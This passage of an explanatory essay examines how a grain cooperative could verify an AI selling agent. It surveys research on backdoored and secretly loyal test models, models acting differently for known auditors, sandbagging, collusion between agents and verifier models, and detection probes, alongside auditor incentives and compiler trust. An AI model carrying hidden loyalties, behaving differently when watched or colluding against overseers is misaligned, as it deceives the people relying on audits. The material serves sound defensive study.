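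These success rates could be too low for a present-day audit, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. They could also be too high, because researchers planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which tends to leave clearer traces than gradual development does. The rates also don't show how often the investigator would accuse an honest model, since all 56 models had a planted behaviour. A model that favours a buyer may be harder to catch if it can't describe the habit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between the success of black-box audits and how readily the test models put their planted bias into words.

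### Loyalty to one party

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower kind of favouritism. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only if the user already held suitable extreme views. The models gave this encouragement about 70% of the time in conversations that met the condition. When another politician's name was substituted, they did so at most once in 100 conversations. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

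The researchers then tried five black-box techniques at several levels of prior knowledge, taking 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level. The techniques detected nothing in 1,350 replies from the three models when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, knew to look for a secret loyalty, or also knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour but not whom it served. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of replies from one model, and most did worse. Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones unless it was given both the politician and the condition.

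This makes a general-purpose assistant hard to audit, because the beneficiary could be anyone in the world. The grain trade is easier. If the firm has 50 regular buyers, the auditor can run 20 simulated sales in the name of each, or 1,000 in all, and compare the prices. Lamerton and Roger suggest this kind of systematic search but expect it to become impractical as the possibilities multiply. If the favour also depends on one of 40 possible circumstances, such as the port or the month, the auditor needs 40,000 simulated sales, and still won't test any circumstance that isn't on the list.

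### Who seems to be asking

The simulated sales are informative only if the agent treats the auditor as it treats a buyer. Anthropic makes the same point about its own audits, saying that the weight of a finding depends on whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. Most research on this has examined whether models recognise that they are being tested, but a study published in August 2026 by Transluce, a research organisation, examined whether they recognise who is testing them.

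In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models tasks from 280 users, whose names, email addresses and occupations appeared in the background information. A quarter of the users were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded other answers slightly more harshly.

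Those averages are tiny, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families. Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

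The models' written reasoning seldom revealed this. In the main experiment, it mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials. Some older models mentioned it often (GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases), but the newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts, and probably nobody deliberately trained the models to make them. But an agent can give a well-known auditor an unrepresentative sample of its conduct even if it isn't deceitful.

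The auditor of the grain agent should therefore pose as a buyer, with a plausible name and trading history, and use the channel that buyers use. The auditor could also replay real negotiations with a line changed. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, warn that such methods could become invalid if a model can recognise that someone has inserted or edited its earlier messages. AuditBench's tool for forcing the opening words of a reply has the same weakness.

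### Internals and training records

Looking inside the model is the usual remedy proposed for the failures of black-box auditing, but so far it has helped less than hoped. In AuditBench, tools that read or adjusted internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the more stringent training against admissions, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Some tools produced the right clue, but the investigator ignored it or chased a false one. Stronger investigators may make better use of the clues. Lamerton and Roger also cite earlier work in which simple probes detected planted backdoors, but they didn't try such methods on their own models.

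A more promising idea is to question a copy that is more likely to reveal what the original hides. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, did this by distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teachers were 14 AuditBench models, and the student was the ordinary Llama model they were made from. It was trained only on the teachers' responses to everyday requests. Under direct questioning, the teachers revealed their hidden behaviour 22% of the time on average and the students 65%, with each measured at the stage of training when it revealed the most. Given three randomly chosen answers, an auditor that didn't know the behaviour could identify at least its topic in 78% of trials with the students and 38% with the teachers.

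One teacher grew more and more excitable as a conversation went on. Its students described this habit more than 80% of the time, even though their training examples were single exchanges and couldn't show it, so they had apparently not just copied what they saw. Distillation also didn't simply make models confess to things. Students of a harmless teacher almost never admitted to 12 of the 14 behaviours, though they admitted to the other two in up to 16.5% of answers.

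The method worked much less well on models given the more stringent training against admissions, and when the student was built from a different base model. The auditor of a rented model would therefore need its developer to supply a suitable earlier version. Prasanna and colleagues also point out that their teacher models weren't working out when it was safe to misbehave, whereas a more capable model might.

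Training records can reveal an intention that is hidden in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mixed their loyalty examples into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 samples for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. At about 3%, one of the top three was. Those results are enough to start an investigation, and the method required no knowledge of the politician. However, other researchers have passed on a trait through data that looks innocent, so clean records aren't conclusive either.

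Records of the agent's conduct can also help once something has gone wrong. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on poisoned training examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run that procedure and learn to recognise it too, so such a backdoor can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a trigger, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger at work. The result might help the cooperative's auditor work out what set off the leaks if the auditor had found a few hundred of them, but not if the auditor had found none. It also doesn't apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which don't enter a model through labels.

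### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to introduce a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. Suppose a model quotes freight charges that should be proportional to distance, and someone has arranged for it to give a false charge at exactly 137 km. The client doesn't ask about 137 km. It picks a random distance, say 500 km, asks for the charges at 500 km and 363 km, and subtracts:

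charge(137) = charge(500) − charge(363).

Each question looks random on its own, so it doesn't reveal which distance the client cares about. If the model is wrong at 1% of distances, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The client can repeat this with other pairs and take the most common result. This stops a backdoor from working without showing the client whether there was one.

The defence depends on a known pattern in the correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for answers that lie close to a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. It could protect a model that calculates freight or adjusts a price for protein content. It could not ensure that a model replies discreetly to a buyer, because a discreet reply can't be calculated from the replies to other buyers.

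Cruder methods exist for conversations. The 2022 paper analyses adding random noise to a model's inputs, which disables any trigger that is small compared with the noise. A cooperative might require something similar, such as a program that rewrites every buyer's message in plain standard wording before the agent reads it. This would probably remove a trigger hidden in the phrasing, but it would leave one hidden in the quantity or the price offered. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the defence can design a trigger to withstand it.

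Another option is to train the model further. In the sandbagging game, training on one worked answer removed the underperformance every time, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training as a precaution, even if they suspect nothing. But the 2022 paper proves that a trainer who expects this can build a model that the usual kind of further training leaves unchanged. The auditor of the grain agent would also have to guess which situations to train on.

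### Models built for inspection

A client could require a training process that prevents the trainer from planting a backdoor, instead of searching the finished model for one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the trainer could prove it had run an agreed program on agreed data. Their white-box backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the client would also have to control those numbers or have several independent servers generate them together.

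Proofs of training are still far too slow for a large language model. They also suit a client who can specify the training exactly and needs only computing power, whereas a cooperative is paying for the firm's expertise and couldn't specify the program. Even training carried out exactly as specified can produce an agent with a bad habit. A proof of training would therefore address deliberate sabotage, which audits are least able to detect, but auditors would still have to look for accidental dispositions, which they have a better chance of finding.

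### What a clean audit is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit would have found something if it had been there. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the agent has a hidden disposition to favour some buyer, and let d be the probability that the audit would detect it. If honest agents always pass, the probability after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

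Suppose the probability p that an agent has a hidden disposition is 10%. A clean audit lowers p to about 4.5% if the audit has the 58% success rate of AuditBench's best tool, but only to 8% if it has the 22% average for the hardest group of models. If the disposition is as narrow as Lamerton and Roger's, and the auditor has no idea whom it serves, a clean black-box audit leaves p at nearly 10%. To lower p from 10% to 1%, an audit would have to detect about 91% of hidden dispositions.

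So the cooperative should ask any auditor for an estimate of d. The auditor could produce one by training known dispositions into some copies of the firm's agent, leaving other copies alone, and having colleagues inspect them all without knowing which are which. This would also measure the rate of false alarms. The estimate would be too optimistic if real dispositions are subtler than planted ones, but the cooperative would learn far more from it than from a list of the tests performed.

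Ordinary carelessness is much easier to rule out. If the agent leaks nothing in 300 realistic simulated sales, the cooperative can be 95% confident that it leaks in no more than about 1% of sales like those. This covers accidental leaks and general habits such as talking too much, but not leaks the agent reserves for one buyer, unless the auditor happened to pose as that buyer.

If a backdoor has a cryptographic key, d is practically zero for any test conversation, so a clean audit doesn't change the cooperative's estimate of p. The cooperative has to base that estimate on what it knows about whoever trained the model. A large developer that has never heard of the cooperative has little reason to plant a trigger for one grain buyer, but a firm that trained the model itself and also trades with that buyer might have one. In that case, the cooperative would do better to spend its money on checks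 that don't depend on the agent's intentions, or to find another firm.

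## Whether auditors and verifier models stay honest

A clean audit should reassure the cooperative only if the auditor would have reported any problem it found. But the firm under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports a problem may lose a customer. Suppose the grain firm's auditor makes a profit of $20,000 a year from the work and expects to keep it for five more years. If the auditor reports that the agent leaks price floors, and the firm hires someone else, the auditor loses $100,000. If a cover-up has a 5% chance of being discovered, reporting the leak makes financial sense only if discovery would cost the auditor more than $2 million. Leniency can also attract business from other firms with something to hide.

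A verifier model doesn't need repeat business, but several models that seem to confirm one another may all be making the same mistake, or may be cooperating with the agent they are supposed to check.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that began in 1996, the more polluting plants had to hire a certified auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

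Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
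2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

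The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports against the repeated readings under both sets of rules.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the legal limit for airborne particles (75% to 100% of it), but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of plants just below the particle limit when the colleges found 14% there.

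Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't have come only from recruiting more honest auditors, because the new incentives also changed how the same auditors behaved.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, describes this as a 28% fall in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

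Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely punished small violations, so honest reports mainly gave the worst polluters a reason to change. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

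The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, though two results offer clues. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked the work, and even with checks, auditors known for leniency would still win business unless they were assigned at random.

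In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state, using software to assign auditors at random. J-PAL reports the policy change but not whether false readings fell across the state. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Certifiers who reveal very little

A certifier can fail the people who rely on it without making a false statement. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns the quality of what sellers offer and decides how much to tell buyers. In a range of circumstances, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

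Suppose selling agents are worth anything from $0 to $100 to a client, evenly spread. Each firm knows what its own agent is worth, but clients don't, so they offer the average value of the agents they might get. If the certifier publishes exact values, its best fee is $25. Only the half of firms with agents worth more than $50 will pay it, because a firm with a $50 agent would have $25 left after the fee, the same as clients would offer for an uncertified agent. The certifier therefore earns an average of $12.50 per firm.

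If the certifier instead gives the same certificate to every agent that isn't worthless, clients will offer $50 for a certified agent and nothing for an uncertified one, which they assume failed. Every firm will therefore pay nearly $50 for the certificate. The certifier earns about four times as much, and clients learn almost nothing from the certificate.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass/fail certificates are also likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. They suggest that a public authority could help by raising the standard. The cooperative has another option, which is to ask how closely an analyst can guess the agent's floor. It should ask for that figure because an agent could meet "the minimum standard for confidentiality" whether the analyst's guess is within $2 or off by $9.

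Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but in that model certifiers choose how much to reveal and don't lie about it. Gujarat's auditors competed too, and the result was cheap, false reports. Competition is much less helpful when certifiers can lie and the firm under inspection chooses among them.

### DigiNotar

Certifiers can also fail through carelessness. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the certificates that web browsers use to confirm they have reached a genuine site. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its network, and in July began issuing false certificates in its name. The security company Fox-IT investigated and identified 531 of them (*Black Tulip*, 2012). One, for Google's sites, was used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

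DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July but didn't promptly tell its customers or the government. The Google certificate became known only on 28 August, when someone posted it publicly. The company went bankrupt soon afterwards.

An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, and PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that its certificate management system met the relevant European standards. But *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that investigators found weak administrator passwords, no antivirus protection and insufficient logging. An assessment dated 27 July had also concluded that the intruder reached two of the certificate servers, when all eight were compromised. The Dutch regulator named PricewaterhouseCoopers as the company's regular auditor but didn't say who had made that assessment, according to Frantzen (2011), in *DigiNotar looses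 their accreditation for qualified certificates*.

None of this shows that an auditor lied, since an auditor who reviews a company's procedures may honestly find them in order without ever trying the passwords. But the case is a warning against relying on reputation alone, because DigiNotar's business depended on being trusted, and the prospect of ruin still didn't make it take basic precautions.

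DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder tampered with them, so Fox-IT could conclude nothing from the absence of suspicious entries. The grain firm likewise controls the log of its agent's conversations, so an auditor needs a copy that the firm can't alter, such as one that each buyer's software signs and stores.

Browsers also accepted certificates from any of about 600 certifiers. ENISA pointed out that this made every site only as safe as the weakest certifier and gave sites little reason to choose a careful one. If the cooperative accepts a certificate from any accredited body, the firm can go to the laxest. ENISA mentions a partial remedy in which a website specifies which certifier it uses. The cooperative could do something similar by listing acceptable certifiers in its contract.

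### Embedded evaluators and employees who talk to them

Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies could compromise their independence through friendship as well as money. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators who join the staff for drinks on Friday nights will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

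The Gujarat experiment is only partly reassuring. It showed that better incentives can change what auditors report, despite psychologists' argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But the Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on evaluators who share an office with the people they evaluate.

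Amodei says that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR has the right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, but this is a safeguard only as long as its staff are willing to embarrass their hosts.

Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord calls for outside auditors without defining independence or who is qualified, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would presumably benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

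Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It gave no further details.

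The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

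These statements don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to keep some information even from an evaluator it has invited in, and OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved. But whoever is right, other employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are permitted will probably have fewer of them. An engineer at the grain firm who knows about a second version of the prompt would have the same reason to avoid talking to the auditor. The firm's contract with its auditor should therefore state what employees may disclose and promise that nobody will lose a job for disclosing it.

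### Remedies for human auditors

Most of the proposed remedies are older than AI. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects methods that governments use against price-fixing and corrupt procurement, including staff rotation and rewards for informants. The evidence is stronger for some remedies than for others.

| Remedy | Evidence in its favour | Reason for caution |
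|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the firm assigns and pays the auditor | Part of the Gujarat package, which cut false reports of compliance by about 80% | Nobody has tested it separately, or on audits of AI |
| Surprise checks of the auditor's work | Part of the same package, and auditors improved elsewhere after being checked | The checkers may start to collude with the auditors |
| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped when it began | It needs a reliable second measurement, which is harder to get for an agent's disposition than for smoke |
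| Rotation of auditors | Idowu and colleagues describe it as a common defence against overseers adopting an industry's outlook | Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing false reports |
| Accreditation and disclosure of conflicts | Desai recommends both | DigiNotar was accredited, and everyone in Gujarat knew who paid the auditors |
| Protection and rewards for informants | Idowu and colleagues cite American experience suggesting that a share of the fines brings in more good tips | There may be no fine to share if the commitment is voluntary |

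A drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the client's business from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better for complicated audits. Long assignments can still be made at random, as long as the client can't end them early.

The cooperative is well placed to use the remedies with the strongest evidence. The firm's 300 clients could each pay their $200 share of the audit into a common fund and draw the auditor by lot from a list they had approved. The firm would only have to grant access. If a second auditor repeated the work in one year out of five, chosen at random, the average cost would rise to $240 per client. An auditor who covered up a leak would then have up to a 20% chance of being caught, instead of 5%, and would gain no future business by it, because the firm would no longer choose the auditor. This would be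 unusual. Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't hire its auditor directly.

### Verifier models that make the same mistake

A firm can shop for a lenient verifier model as easily as for a lenient auditor, so the cooperative should choose both the model and its prompt.

The natural next step is to use several models, but how much this helps depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose one agent in ten is deceptive. Each verifier misses 30% of deceptive agents and passes every honest one. If m is the probability that a deceptive agent passes all the checks, the earlier formula for a clean audit puts the chance that an agent which has passed them is deceptive at

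0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9).

Going from one verifier to three independent ones lowers m from 0.3 to 0.3³, or 0.027, and the remaining doubt from 3.2% to 0.3%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the three verifiers share a fault that makes them pass everyone. Then m is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 0.22, and the doubt is 2.4%. The second and third verifiers help very little. Adding more doesn't help much either, because m can never fall below 0.2.

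| What the agent has passed | Chance that it is deceptive |
|---|---|
| One verifier | 3.2% |
| Three independent verifiers | 0.3% |
| Three verifiers with a 20% chance of a shared fault | 2.4% |
| Any number of verifiers with the same chance of a shared fault | At least 2.2% |
| One of those faulty-prone models, and a human auditor who misses 30% but doesn't share the fault | 1.4% |

A single model and a human auditor together do better than three models that may share a fault, even though the auditor is no more accurate than any of the models, because the auditor's mistakes have different causes from the models' mistakes.

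Verifier models could share a fault because they have a common origin. Three copies of one model, given the same prompt and the same log, will tend to overlook the same things, and a backdoor in the original would be in all three. Models from different developers are safer, but they may also have learned from similar text and training methods. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, Amanda Askell's name had a similar effect on nearly all the models, regardless of developer. This shows that an odd sensitivity can appear across the industry, although it isn't a failure to detect deception. The bias towards longer answers could likewise let a deceptive agent fool several judges at once.

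The fault may also lie outside the models. If the grain firm removes a conversation from the log, every verifier that reads the log will miss it, whoever built the verifier. An auditor might find the missing conversation by asking buyers for their own copies.

### Collusion between models

Verifiers might also collude with the agent, or with one another, against the people they work for. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models do something like this. Groups of agents discussed a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs or arranging transfers of hospital patients, and then acted. In the main test, two of the agents also had a secret channel, but no instruction to use it against the others.

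The researchers used a language model to look for collusion in the conversations, and separately calculated how far the pair's actions had lowered the group's score below its normal level. Most of the nineteen models they tried had some tendency to collude without being asked. They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often went on to act normally. A monitor would therefore overstate the damage if it read only the messages, and miss the plans if it watched only the actions.

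This is worrying, but some of the behaviour called "collusion" here is mild. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' examples, an agent messages its partner to say which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. That would be ordinary teamwork if the others could see the message. The agents were also colleagues on a task, whereas a verifier's job is to find fault. Still, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites reports of collusion among agents that review each other's work as one of the reasons for its research.

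The cooperative can deny its verifier a private channel to the grain agent, but it can't cut off all contact, because the verifier has to read what the agent writes. Language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text. A monitor that reads the same text may miss it, so researchers have tried probing the models' internal activity for collusion.

Earlier probes for collusion seemed almost perfect, but Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the tests were too easy, because every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a private instruction to push the group towards the wrong option. They also added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it.

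They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. One published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than chance. Their version of another detector flagged 88% of the colluders but also 85% of the refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 when they removed the instruction to collude from the model's context, so the probes were mostly detecting that instruction.

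Earlier results also looked better than they should have because of when detection was measured. A rule that looked only at the votes scored 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the discussion before the vote helped little, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the wrong option by then.

Some of the study's results are encouraging. When agents with identical instructions could choose whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 even with the instruction removed. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts. Probes also scored 0.995 on agents that had acquired the goal through training, without any instruction. This case most closely resembles a panel of verifiers with a common hidden loyalty, though the probes may have detected some other trace of that training. The probes also need access to the models' internals,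 which the cooperative won't have if it rents its verifiers.

Idowu and colleagues suggest setting the agents against one another. Cartels often break up because the first member to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European cartel to which it belonged. A platform could similarly reward the first agent to report a conspiracy, or run agents whose only job is to report one. This might work between models with different goals, but copies of one model could all stay silent for the same reason. Penalties have some support from a simulation of pricing programs, in which collusion almost disappeared as the penalty rose. But Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can escape penalties by using a slightly altered model, much as a firm can rename an agent with a bad record.

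### Testing for independence

The cooperative can test whether its verifiers fail together by using surprise checks like those in Gujarat. It can send all three verifiers a copy of the grain agent that has been trained to leak, like the copies used to measure an auditor's detection rate, and present it as an ordinary agent. If the verifiers are independent, the planted agent has a 2.7% chance of passing all three. If any verifier catches it, they don't share the fault that makes them pass every agent, and the doubt about the real agent returns to 0.3%. If all three pass it, the probability of a shared fault rises from 20% to about 90%.

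A single planted agent is thus more useful than a fourth verifier, at least against a fault this crude. A narrower fault might affect only agents that favour one particular buyer, so the cooperative should vary the agents it plants. As with the collusion probes, a verifier may recognise the marks of artificial training instead of the leaking, and would then do well on planted agents and badly on real ones. The cooperative could expose this by also submitting copies that have had similar training but don't leak, because such a verifier would reject them too.

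Different brand names are weak evidence that verifiers are independent. The cooperative has better evidence if the verifiers draw on different records and don't miss the same planted agents, and if the firm can't choose or dismiss them. A sensible arrangement would combine a verifier model the clients choose with a human auditor they draw by lot and pay from their fund. Someone would still have to prepare the planted agents and keep them secret from the verifiers and the firm, and the cooperative would have to trust that person.

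## Where trust comes to rest

Whoever keeps the planted agents secret is one more delegate that the cooperative cannot check. Sceptics think every arrangement described so far has this flaw, because delegation changes whom the cooperative depends on without removing the dependence. The cooperative can't tell whether the grain agent keeps its promise, so it hires an auditor. It can't tell whether the auditor is honest, so it relies on an accreditation body, and it knows even less about accreditation than about auditing. At each step it can look for another verifier, accept circular verification (the auditor vouches for the software used to check the auditor), or stop at somebody it simply trusts.

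Delegation may even make things worse. If a promise can be relied on only when the auditor, the accreditor and the software are all sound, each added party is another possible point of failure. Three parties that are each 90% reliable, and fail independently, are all sound only 73% of the time. A delegate with 300 clients is also a better target for a bribe than a delegate with one. The cooperative also has to choose its delegates with the same limited knowledge that led it to delegate.

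### The corrupted compiler

Computer scientists know this regress from *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the machine runs. The compiler is a program too, and usually an earlier version of the same compiler translated it. Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this:

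1. The attacker adds instructions to the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more instructions so that, whenever it compiles the compiler itself, it inserts both sets of additions.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the resulting binary.
4. The attacker deletes all the additions from the source.

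Anyone who now reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, but the installed binary puts the additions back into every later version of the compiler. Thompson's moral was, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The cooperative has written none of the code it depends on. Any programmer could read the short barrier that refuses contracts below $200, but someone else's compiler turned it into the program that runs.

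David A. Wheeler published a reply called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. It requires the suspect binary (A), its published source (S) and a second compiler with a different origin (T).

1. Compile S with A. The result should be A again.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. As files, A and B will differ, because T translates in its own way. But if A is honest they do the same job, because they come from the same source.
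3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B are two versions of one program. Given the same input, they produce the same output, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions, it copied them into its output in the first step. But A had no part in making C, so C lacks them and the comparison fails. In his thesis, Wheeler used the method to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and to confirm that a binary of GCC, a large compiler in everyday use, matched its source.

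The main assumption is that nothing in T tampers with the compilation of S in the same way. T can be slow or have unrelated bugs. The compilers must also always give the same output for the same input, and the computer that makes the comparison must be trustworthy. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

Wheeler's method still involves some dependence, but a much weaker kind. The sceptic's calculation assumed that every party had to be sound, whereas here an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. If each of three parties has the same 90% reliability, failures are again independent, and any one honest party can expose a fraud, the chance of exposing it is 99.9%. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* similarly answers "who verifies the verifier?" with code that both sides can audit and several mechanisms that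 an attacker would have to compromise together.

### Seventeen million lines

The largest test of this reply so far comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns where the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that no human-readable paper came with the code. Even at a page a minute, which is faster than anyone reads mathematics, reading that many pages for eight hours a day would take about a year and a half.

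The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The declaration answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Question | Who or what answered it | What people still had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the definition | The experts' reading of one line and the definitions behind it |
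| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people, who all got the same exported file | Their computers, and Lean's software |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent comparison programs | That the two programs don't share a fault |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers | That no fault let an invalid proof past all of them |

The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that more than 700 people have contributed to the library. The statement says that if the zeta function is zero at a point s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* explains that two files contain everything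 the release claims, and the other 175,185 contain the proof. The checkers verify the proof, so people have to read only a page or so, along with the library definitions it uses.

The release also proves a similar statement about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The lines that state this result were written for the release, so fewer people had reviewed them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. Two of the lines limit the statement to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If the condition were "at least 0", the statement would include zeros that break the rule and would be false. Checking the condition therefore takes a person who knows which version mathematicians mean.

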